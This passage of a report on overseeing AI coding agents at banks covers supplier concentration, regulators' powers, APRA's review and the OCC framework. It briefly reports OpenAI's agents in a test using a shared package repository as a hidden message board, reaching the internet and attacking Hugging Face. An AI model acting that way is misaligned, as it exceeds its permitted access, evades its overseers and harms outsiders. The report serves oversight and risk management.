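A bank could protect itself from a supplier's decisions by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained model, and running it on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology. The report relies on unnamed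 sources, and asking about the technology doesn't amount to banning it. Larkmoor would still be unwise to make a Chinese model its only fallback, since the authorities could restrict it just when the bank needs it. It should also ask its tool vendors which models their products are built on, because a vendor can adapt a Chinese model and sell it under its own name.

### Supervisors who oversee suppliers directly

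Some supervisors deal with large suppliers themselves, because a single bank can't see how many others depend on the same company.

Under DORA, the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which suppliers are critical to the financial sector. They consider how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first 19 suppliers on 18 November, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

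One of the three authorities then acts as lead overseer for each supplier. It can demand information, inspect the supplier, issue recommendations and impose fines if the supplier does not cooperate. As a last resort, a bank's own supervisor can order the bank to suspend a service until the supplier has dealt with the risks, so direct oversight could also trigger an exit plan. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the authorities will have over American companies, even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries.

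In the United Kingdom, the Treasury designates critical third parties, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It named four cloud companies in July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that a second group in November brought the total to nine. The designated companies must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly, according to Tech Monitor, but the regulators oversee only specific services.

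The American law is older and has no designation step. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company to perform certain services, the bank's federal regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act lists tasks such as posting deposits, calculating interest and bookkeeping, along with "similar functions". A coding tool only helps the bank's staff write programs that do such work, so the Act may not cover the tool vendor, let alone the vendor's model supplier.

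| | EU, DORA | UK, critical third parties | US, Bank Service Company Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the supplier | The three European authorities | The Treasury | Nobody, because coverage depends on the service |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 | No designations |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None | Not applicable |

Neither European nor British authorities had designated Anthropic or OpenAI. They had designated Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell coding tools and AI models, but mainly as cloud companies, and British oversight may not extend to their coding products.

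Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, though there is no timetable. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes that a supplier can also apply for designation. In Britain, a parliamentary committee's January report on AI in finance urged the Treasury to use its powers, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

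The European authorities base their choice on the registers that banks submit. These registers include the model supplier behind a coding tool only if the tool supports a critical or important function. If many banks decide that their coding tools do not support such a function, the authorities may underestimate how many banks rely on the same model.

Designation would give supervisors information that Larkmoor can't obtain, such as how a model supplier tests its updates, but the bank would still need its own exit plan.

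### Whether shared models endanger the financial system

The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that an incident at one large technology supplier could affect many banks. OSFI raises the same concern about AI and warns of correlated impacts across institutions. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a third party, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*. A survey by British regulators found AI from outside suppliers in just over half of the AI systems that mattered most to firms, according to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Neither figure is specific to coding tools.

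The theory in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) is that a financial system normally survives because banks make different mistakes at different times. If many banks' agents run on one model, a fault in it affects them all at once, and adding more banks does not spread the risk. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.

Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. On average, one bank a year will have such a failure, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is about one in 13 million. If the failures all come from one shared model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 banks have one in the same year.

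Nagaraj and Lee measure this with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst outcomes. In the worst 1% of years, independent failures affect an average of about 4.4% of banks when there are 100 banks, and about 2% when there are 1,000. With a single shared model, the share stays at 100% however many banks there are. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this minimum, and that only preventing the harm or reducing the shared dependence lowers it. They also find that institutions will invest too little in prevention because much of the benefit goes to others. Larkmoor, for instance, would pay the whole cost of switching to a less popular model but share the gain in stability with every other bank.

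Nagaraj and Lee's argument depends on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action. This is reasonable for an agent that can delete a live database, but not for one that proposes a change and waits for a person to approve it. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave measuring real systems as an open problem.

One objection is that coding tools are easy to replace. If a popular model disappeared tomorrow, banks would release new software more slowly, but customers could still withdraw money and make payments. Losing a cloud host would harm a bank much more. The objection is convincing for outages and discontinued models, at least while enough staff can still maintain the code.

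An exit plan does not remove shared faults, because the code a tool wrote stays in place after the bank replaces the tool. Kahn and Hastings found that different AI products can write the same security flaws. A criminal who learns to exploit a common flaw at one bank might therefore succeed at others, though the banks would not necessarily fail together, since their programs, tests and release dates differ. A compromised update to a popular agent would be worse, because an attacker could reach many banks on the same day and choose when to act. Banks can reduce that risk without giving up the popular model by installing updates at different times and keeping agents away from live systems.

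## What auditors and supervisors check and what they have found

Internal auditors and examiners check whether a bank's controls work well, since they can work badly even when the bank has a full supplier inventory, a signed contract and an approval for every code change. Both groups have checked suppliers and software changes for decades, but a coding agent can change between their visits, and many auditors don't know how to test one.

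### How auditors and examiners gather evidence

Suppose Larkmoor's internal auditors want to know whether a second developer reviews every change the agent writes. They first read the review policy and the code platform's settings to learn what the bank intended. Then they interview developers, one of whom may mention that nobody reads changes properly on the last day of the month. They draw a sample, perhaps 25 changes from the past quarter, and check each one for a reviewer's name and comments. They can also test the control by submitting a harmless change through the agent and trying to approve it from the account of the developer who prompted it. If the approval goes through, the control has failed.

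Examiners work in much the same way. The OCC's *Community Bank Supervision*, an older handbook, describes validation as a combination of observation, inquiry and testing. The OCC's *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships* directs examiners to consider what auditors and the risk function have already done, and notes that an examination will seldom need every step. According to Banking Exchange's *Third-party scrutiny expands at OCC*, examiners begin by asking for the bank's full inventory of suppliers.

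These habits save time, but they work less well for coding tools than for payment processors. An examiner who starts from Larkmoor's inventory is unlikely to ask about a free editor extension that is missing from it. An examiner who relies on the internal audit report may not notice if the auditors did not understand the agent.

When OCC examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which the bank has to correct. The OCC's *Appeal of Composite Rating, Component Rating, Matters Requiring Attention* (2024) describes a bank's appeal of such a finding about its third-party risk management, along with its overall rating. Most findings never become public, because US law treats them as confidential and banks generally may not share them with each other. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors list this among the problems to solve in the longer term.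 Larkmoor therefore can't learn from what examiners found in a competitor's coding agent.

Evidence such as a list of everything Larkmoor's agent can access would help an attacker choose a target. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that US regulators will limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it at the bank, and will tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromises its data.

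### Why samples suit coding agents badly

A sample is useful only if the items in it resemble the rest. Auditors test a control that people carry out, such as a manager's signature, by picking items from across the whole period. They often test an automated control, such as a program that blocks payments above a limit, by checking one case and confirming that nobody has changed the program since. Neither method suits a coding agent, because it may handle the same request differently on the next attempt and the vendor can change it without leaving a trace in the bank's records.

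Suppose an update makes Larkmoor's agent worse for 11 working days, roughly as long as the Claude Code memory bug lasted in spring 2026. An auditor who tests the agent on one random day in a 250-day working year has a 96% chance of missing the fault. Sampling 25 agent-written changes from across the year would be better, but there is still a 32% chance that none of them dates from those 11 days. On average, the sample would include about one change from that period, and an auditor could easily put one bad change in 25 down to chance.

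Auditors are also unlikely to find rare failures in a small sample. If all 25 changes had a proper review, the auditors can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of all changes lacked one. At 1,000 changes a day, more than 100 could lack one each day. With a conventional control, auditors can compensate by checking the platform setting that blocks unapproved changes, but no setting can show that the reviewer read the code.

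Larkmoor's auditors could sample by version instead of by date. With twelve updates a year and 25 changes sampled from each version, they would read 300 changes, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each. This would catch some of the faults a new version introduces, but not those from an update the vendor never announced.

Another option is to monitor all of an agent's activity instead of reviewing samples. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), which represent large American and foreign banks, wrote in July to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities. They said that banks often use AI tools to do this monitoring in near real time. This removes the sampling problem, but somebody has to check the monitoring AI. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the 20,000 commands that Larkmoor's agent runs each day,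 staff would have 400 false alarms a day to deal with and would soon stop reading them carefully.

### APRA's review of large Australian firms

The most detailed public findings come from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, the companies that run Australia's pension funds. In late 2025, APRA examined how some of the largest firms in all three industries were using AI. It published the results on 30 April 2026 in a letter to every firm it regulates. The letter is mainly for boards, and an attachment gives more detail for the executives in charge of risk, technology and security.

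All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trialling or introducing it in software engineering. APRA (2026) found that the firms' controls had not kept pace.

Many directors were still learning what they needed to know about the technology to challenge management. APRA found that boards were strongly interested in productivity and customer experience, but relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. A vendor presenting to Larkmoor's board would probably show how many hours the agent saves, but would be unlikely to mention that the vendor can rewrite the agent's instructions without notice. APRA expects a board to understand the technology well enough to set the direction, and to agree in advance on the signs that would make the bank step in.

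APRA found that when AI is embedded in developer tools or other software, the bank may not be able to see which model it depends on, what data the model was trained on or which fourth parties are involved. The bank then can't judge the tool's performance and security for itself. Some firms also relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incidents or changes in how the supplier handles data. These are most of the terms Larkmoor would want for its agent.

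APRA found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted development were straining change and release controls. It does not describe the strain, but it was probably similar to that at the software firm He and colleagues studied, where there were twice as many changes for each reviewer and fewer comments. APRA also found gaps in security testing. It expects firms to robustly test AI-generated code and the components and libraries the code uses.

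Identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to AI agents. Staff were also using AI tools outside the approved controls, and many firms tried to stop this with a policy or by checking afterwards. At Larkmoor, that would mean telling developers not to paste code into a private chatbot and reading the network logs at the end of the month, when any pasted code would already have left the bank. APRA would prefer technical restrictions that stop code from leaving.

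Few firms could show robust contingency plans or a tested way to replace a critical AI provider. APRA expects credible fallbacks wherever AI supports a critical operation, and wants firms to consider industry-wide failures as well as failures of their own supplier.

The finding about audit may matter most, because it affects how much anyone can trust the other findings. Many internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and AI-assisted code generation. Checks often came after the firm had deployed the system. Different teams reviewed security, data, models and suppliers separately, so they could all miss a weakness that involved several of these areas. APRA also noted a reliance on samples and on checks made at a single date, which it calls "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". That description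 only partly fits a coding agent, whose model does not normally learn from the bank's work while in use. However, the product around the model does change, and a single check misses those changes just as easily.

APRA also criticised firms for treating AI as "just another technology". Most recognised that existing standards apply to AI, but few had worked out how to apply them in practice, such as who monitors a system once it is running or how to retire it. APRA has no separate rulebook for AI, but it objected that firms applied the general rules without adjusting them.

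The letter is guidance, but the standards behind it are binding. APRA warns that it will take stronger supervisory action, and may pursue enforcement, against firms that do not manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. It also plans to speak to AI suppliers.

### What a review of selected firms cannot show

APRA's review shows that these weaknesses exist at large institutions, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of Australian banks have them. APRA chose the firms it examined, does not name them or say how many there were, and reports its findings in words like "some", "few" and "many". If it visited ten firms, "few" might mean two, and a different choice of firms could have changed the wording. APRA also does not separate banks from insurers and superannuation trustees, so a particular weakness may have been found mostly at insurers.

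Smaller firms could be better or worse off than the largest banks. If those banks can't find enough auditors who understand agents, a bank with two people managing 300 vendors probably can't either. But a small bank that buys most of its software may have few developers, so its release controls may be under no strain.

The review also measured controls rather than harm. APRA gives no count of incidents, so it is unclear whether strained release controls led to more faulty releases. The evidence dates from late 2025, before the Hugging Face intrusion prompted some banks to tighten their agents' access and before the models became as capable as they are now.

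Even so, this is better evidence than a survey, because APRA can check a firm's answers and has no product to sell. A supervisor looking for weaknesses will naturally report them, but APRA had good reason to describe them carefully, since the firms it examined would read the letter.

### Questions in American examinations

American supervisors have published their questions but few of their findings. In June 2026, Reuters reported some of the questions the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask about AI in routine examinations. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), examiners asked whether an AI system could access or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether vendors and their subcontractors met the same governance and security standards as the bank, and what the bank would do if the AI failed.

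Larkmoor could answer the question about access by showing the agent's account and permissions. It would struggle with the one about subcontractors, because it may never have seen its model supplier's internal policies. An honest answer would include what the bank doesn't know and how it limits the agent as a result. Reuters' unnamed sources said regulators were asking the questions to learn how banks use AI, so a poor answer in June may have had no immediate consequences.

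Anand and colleagues report that by October three US regulators were asking whether banks use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. They also mention an attack on South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used Claude Code and a Chinese-developed agent. Examiners therefore have reason to ask about coding agents both because banks use them and because criminals can use the same products.

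State supervisors have gone further in writing down their questions. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide for state examiners who assess AI at state-chartered banks and licensed nonbank companies, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the guide sets out questions, documents to request and risk tiers, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. That figure is by number of banks, not assets, and most of the largest banks have national charters. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, so it could face two sets of questions about the same coding tool. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the states are defining this oversight without a comprehensive federal rule.

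### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC published its own framework, which it describes as the first guidance on how examiners should review banks' use of AI. The framework is most relevant to generative and agentic AI, because the April guidance on model risk already covers other kinds. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, which a human then edited and approved. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

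The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The questions in the right-hand column are illustrations for Larkmoor and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question about Larkmoor's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Can it only propose changes, or also release them? |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | How many payments could go wrong before anyone noticed? |
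| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Which account does it use, and what else can that account open? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Who owns the agent, and who hears about its failures? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | How long did the last shutdown rehearsal take? |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | What has the bank tested since the vendor's last update? |

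The OCC places third-party and vendor risk under assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. This is unusual, since banks tend to think of supplier risk as something they deal with before signing a contract. The placement suggests that an examiner should ask for evidence that a supplier's controls are still working, as well as the contract and last year's security report.

According to Morrison Foerster, the scope and frequency of a bank's model checks may depend on how much it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. A bank may also review privacy again when the provider or the model changes, and report to management on how concentrated its suppliers are. Larkmoor could repeat the model checks, privacy review and concentration report when its coding agent gets a new model.

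Nearly all of this is optional, because the framework sets no expectations for banks and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. If Larkmoor had never rehearsed a shutdown, an examiner could not cite it for breaking the framework and would have to connect the omission to an existing duty, such as the duty to operate safely. But Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not legally binding. A careful compliance officer will probably use the sixteen components as a checklist.

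The OCC and APRA both want banks to manage AI within their existing risk frameworks, and both recognise that AI can change the risks those frameworks deal with. The OCC, which tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, is more worried about creating a second set of rules. APRA objects to firms treating AI as just another technology and is more worried about those that see no need to adjust their existing frameworks.

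### Five countries compared

Britain relies mainly on general rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS2/21, on outsourcing and third-party risk, has applied since March 2022 and covers audit rights, subcontractors and exit plans for important suppliers. It predates coding agents and has no measures specific to them. Anand and colleagues, citing three unnamed people, report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because the two central banks fear that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had expected. These plans cover attacks and failures in general.

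| Country | Document | Force | Suppliers | AI-written code | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | APRA's letter, April 2026 | Minimum expectations, with binding standards behind them | Map the whole supply chain, including fourth parties, and plan credible exits | Robust security testing | Strong access management and controls on autonomous workflows |
| United States | OCC framework, November 2026 | Guides examiners and sets no expectations for banks | Part of assurance | Not among the uses it names, though security controls may cover development | Tighter limits as the consequences of failure grow |
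| Canada | OSFI bulletin, July 2026 | Measures that banks "can consider" | Include suppliers' contingency plans in exercises | Check for vulnerabilities before release | Separate identities, short-lived access, approval for high-impact actions |
| Germany | BaFin guidance, December 2025 | Help with applying DORA, which is binding | DORA's rules on contracts and exits | The same tests as for code that people write | DORA's general rules on access |
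| United Kingdom | SS2/21, in effect since March 2022 | Supervisory expectations | Audit rights, subcontractors and exit plans for important suppliers | No specific measure | No specific measure |

OSFI gives the most detailed advice on how to control an agent, but a Canadian bank may decide against any item in it. In Germany the law is strict about suppliers' contracts but not specific to AI. Of the five, only the Australian document, APRA's letter, reports what the supervisor found when it looked inside firms. A bank elsewhere can therefore use the letter as a list of things to check, even if its own supervisor has asked for none of them.

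If Larkmoor operated in all five countries, it could meet most of the expectations with one set of controls. A separate account for each agent, security tests on the agent's code and a tested exit plan would be useful in every country. The countries would differ mainly in the consequences for the bank if it had none of these.

### Whether supervision should be stricter

On 10 June 2026, the FSB published a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, including the role of the board, human oversight and third-party risk. The practices would not be directly binding, but national supervisors often draw on the FSB's work, so the banks had reason to argue about the details.

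In their reply of 22 July, the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers support the FSB's general approach, which adjusts safeguards to the risk of each use, but object to supervisors turning the practices into rigid AI checklists. They argue that detailed requirements would quickly go out of date and that staff would fill in forms instead of managing important risks. They also say banks would fall behind nonbank competitors that face no such requirements, and some activity might move to those companies. The groups add that not using AI is risky too, because attackers will use it whether or not a bank's defenders do.

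Their objection to documentation is strongest where vendors add AI to products without mentioning it. A bank can't record every instance of AI in its supply chain if its suppliers don't know about them all either. The groups would rather focus on what AI systems produce, and have suppliers disclose more in a standard format, such as an "AI Bill of Materials" that lists a product's components. They point to a Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires developers of certain decision-making systems to document them and notify customers of material updates. That law was not written for coding agents, but Larkmoor would welcome the same duty for them.

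A bank should still list the tools it chose itself. Larkmoor bought its agent, knows who uses it and can record its permissions, so APRA's request for an inventory of AI tools is reasonable, even if asking for a complete map of every supplier's AI would not be.

The groups also doubt that a bank can always replace an AI vendor, since a new model behaves differently and the alternatives may depend on the same few suppliers. They want supervisors to accept fallbacks and continuity plans where replacement isn't feasible. The disagreement is small for coding tools, because the FSB's draft already allows a bank to plan on continuing a service manually. Developers can write code by hand as long as the bank keeps enough people who know how.

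The groups' case for less human oversight is weaker. They say firms have found that AI agents overseeing other agents, with human monitoring at set stages, can be more accurate than people in certain contexts. This is plausible for a task such as reading 20,000 commands, but the groups give no figures. They also cautioned regulators against over-emphasising extreme scenarios, nine days after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. By November, several American banks were separating their own agents from critical systems.

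Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, takes a position close to the banks'. She favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*, 2026). In September she said that boards and managers should work actively to prevent cyber incidents, but that supervisors should adjust their oversight to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'*, 2026).

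Critics think American supervision has already become too light. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. She argued that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI risks. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC had proposed reserving formal findings mostly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances.

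Such a limit matters more for coding agents than for many other products, because a weakness can be obvious long before it causes any harm. Suppose an examiner discovers that Larkmoor's agent runs under an account that could delete a live payments database. No harm has occurred, and perhaps none will. If the bar for criticism is high, the examiner may only be able to mention the problem in conversation, and Larkmoor's engineers can put off fixing it. But banks complain that examiners ask for too much paperwork, and a lower bar could make that worse.

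State attorneys general also want a stricter approach, but they have asked Congress for it. Pape contrasts their request with the federal agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The attorneys general see AI as a threat to the financial system, so they consider that gap especially serious. A law would be firmer than guidance that examiners may or may not apply, but Congress could take years to pass one, and its definition of an agent might be out of date by then.

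Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, thinks examiners can do a good deal without waiting for rules, because they already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. Current practice partly supports his view. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC routinely review how banks manage their suppliers, and the 2023 guidance does not stop examiners from asking for an agent's permissions or logs. But people who can use these tools well are hard to find. APRA found that many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess agents, and supervisors compete with banks and AI companies for the same specialists.

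Existing rules allow an examiner to ask Larkmoor for a shutdown rehearsal at night, but the examiner would have to know to ask about the background jobs. If the shutdown failed, the examiner's options would depend on the agencies' threshold for criticism.

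## Which lessons apply to AI agents outside banking

Hospitals, government departments and AI companies also run agents that can damage live systems, usually without anything like a bank's risk function. Whether they should copy banks depends partly on whether supervision makes banks safer.

### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need a case where it changed for a reason unrelated to the banks' condition. Supervisors pay most attention to the banks that already worry them, so comparing closely supervised banks with the rest would be misleading.

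Thrifts, also called savings and loan associations, mostly made home loans. A regional Federal Home Loan Bank supervised those in Texas, Arkansas and three other states. When it moved at short notice from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned, leaving only two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Normal supervision did not return for about two years. In the later years of the thrift crisis, each supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

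*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares thrifts in this district with thrifts elsewhere that followed the same federal regulations. The affected thrifts raised the share of their assets in risky real estate investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent thrifts. Similar commercial banks in the same area, which had a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, which is evidence against a regional slump as the cause. An earlier version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) found that the extra risk taking stopped after examiners and supervisors arrived from other parts of the country. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners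 Left* reports that 250 were sent in 1986.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied a smaller difference in supervision. The largest banks in each supervisory district get more of the supervisors' time, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank can therefore get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere just because the other banks in its district are smaller. Banks that got more attention held less risky loans and were less sensitive to downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less. They also had fewer bad loans relative to total loans, yet kept similar reserves against losses (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, 2020).

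Federal Reserve employees wrote both studies, and the Federal Reserve has an interest in showing that supervision works. But the thrift study is hard to dismiss, because the supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the thrifts. Together the studies are good evidence that supervision reduces lending risk. Neither study covers AI, and both measure supervision as a whole, so they can't show whether a supplier inventory or an exit plan helps.

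### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows computers to detect attacks. The update made Falcon look for a twenty-first piece of data when it had only twenty, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million devices by then, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, including about $1.15 billion in banking.

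Banks already had supplier rules at the time, and the joint American guidance was a year old. Ordinary due diligence was unlikely to rule out CrowdStrike, a leading company in its field. Customers could delay new versions of the program but not this kind of update, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once, so banks had no chance to test it through their change management. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them.

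A coding agent's vendor can likewise change the agent's system prompt for all customers at once, without their approval. Tested recovery plans may have shortened the outage at some banks, so it does not show that the bank regimes are useless. DORA did not apply until the following January, so the outage did not test it.

### What the practices need in order to work

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test case because OpenAI was running its own agents and no bank supervisor oversaw it. A bank's practices would have helped with some parts of the problem but not others.

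A complete inventory needs a point that every agent has to pass through, such as the office that issues accounts. An AI company is well placed to have such a point, since its agents run on its own models and it can count every run. OpenAI knew it was testing these agents, but it also needed to list the package repository they shared, which let them exchange messages and reach the internet. Hospitals have a more basic problem, because they buy software and equipment from many suppliers, any of which may add an agent in an update. US federal departments have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, which is a good start, but an agent's permissions can change many times between lists.

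Hospitals may rank agents by consequence better than banks do, because clinicians already think in terms of harm to patients. An agent that edits the program for drug doses needs a higher rank than one that edits the car park's website. A government department has to consider people who can't go elsewhere, such as a claimant whose benefits stop because of a faulty change. OpenAI's test would probably have ranked low on a bank's usual form because it involved no customers and no live product, yet it harmed another company. An organisation that runs capable agents therefore has to include outsiders when it estimates the consequences.

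In banking, responsibility stays with the bank that uses a vendor, partly because a supervisor can penalize the bank for a failure. Patients can sue a hospital, although a small hospital may be no more able to inspect an agent than its patients are. Fining a government department mostly moves public money around, so the consequences have to fall on the officials in charge. An AI company that uses its own agents can't blame a vendor. But the bank rules deal mainly with harm to the bank and its customers, and Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor its supplier in the test. Outsiders need some other protection, such as a right to compensation.

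Independent challenge needs people who understand the agent, do not depend on its success and can get it stopped. AI companies have more people who understand the agent than almost any other organization, but those people often own shares in the company. One of OpenAI's teams noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack, but the warning did not reach anyone who could act on it. Hospitals have quality and compliance officers, but few of them can read code. Government departments have independent inspectors general and auditors, but they would need the specialist skills that APRA found missing in financial firms.

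Outside checks on AI companies are still weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what the evaluators do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor the company hires can still be useful, but it has a reason not to upset its client.

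A tested exit requires another way to do the work and a rehearsal to show that it works. Many hospitals already practise working on paper when their record systems fail, and they could practise working without agents in the same way. A government department may find a permanent replacement harder, because a new public contract can take many months. An AI company can't really leave its own model, but it can prepare to shut its agents down quickly and go back to an older model or to people. A shutdown plan also depends on someone noticing the problem. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face cut the agents off before OpenAI had discovered the wider activity.

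Incident reporting needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and someone who can compare reports from different organisations. American banks have 36 hours to report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements this law will affect AI governance elsewhere. Hospitals and departments have their own reporting duties, mostly for stolen data, faulty equipment and cyberattacks. If an agent uses a valid password to delete a database, the deletion may fit none of these definitions, since nobody broke in and nothing was stolen.

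### What banks have that others lack

These practices work in banks partly because of the powers and people behind them. The table compares American institutions.

| | Large bank | Hospital | Federal department | AI company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A licence that an authority can withdraw | Yes | Yes, from the state | No | No general licence in law |
| Inspectors with legal access to records | Examiners, all year round | State inspectors, mainly for patient care | Inspectors general and congressional auditors | No permanent inspectors |
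| Confidential findings | Yes, by law | For some reports on patient safety | For some, though many audits are public | Mostly by private agreement |
| Staff paid to disagree | Risk function and internal audit | Quality and compliance officers | Inspectors general and security officials | Safety and security teams, which management can reorganise |

Hospital oversight is the closest to bank supervision, but hospital inspectors look at infection control and staffing much more than at software. A government department has strong auditors but no licence that a regulator could revoke. At an AI company, nearly all outside oversight depends on what the company agrees to.

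Confidentiality is the least obvious of the four. A bank can admit to an examiner that it doesn't know what its agent can access, without alarming depositors or informing attackers. An AI company may look less hard for weaknesses if it has to publish every one it finds. But secrecy also hides failures from the people they affect. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations complained that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Confidential supervision answers this complaint only if the supervisor can force companies to fix the problems it finds. The groups want mandatory, independent audits that also cover models companies use only internally.

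### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act would give AI companies something like a bank's resident examiners. Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models. States could set stricter rules. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

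Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including victims like Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge.

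American supervisors assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, often working in the banks' own offices. These teams learn who really makes decisions, and can ask about a problem the same day instead of waiting for next year's examination. Examiners mostly check how a bank manages its risks, whereas an AI evaluator would test the product directly. An AI company would therefore find it harder to satisfy an evaluator with a well-written policy, provided the evaluator can test the version the company uses.

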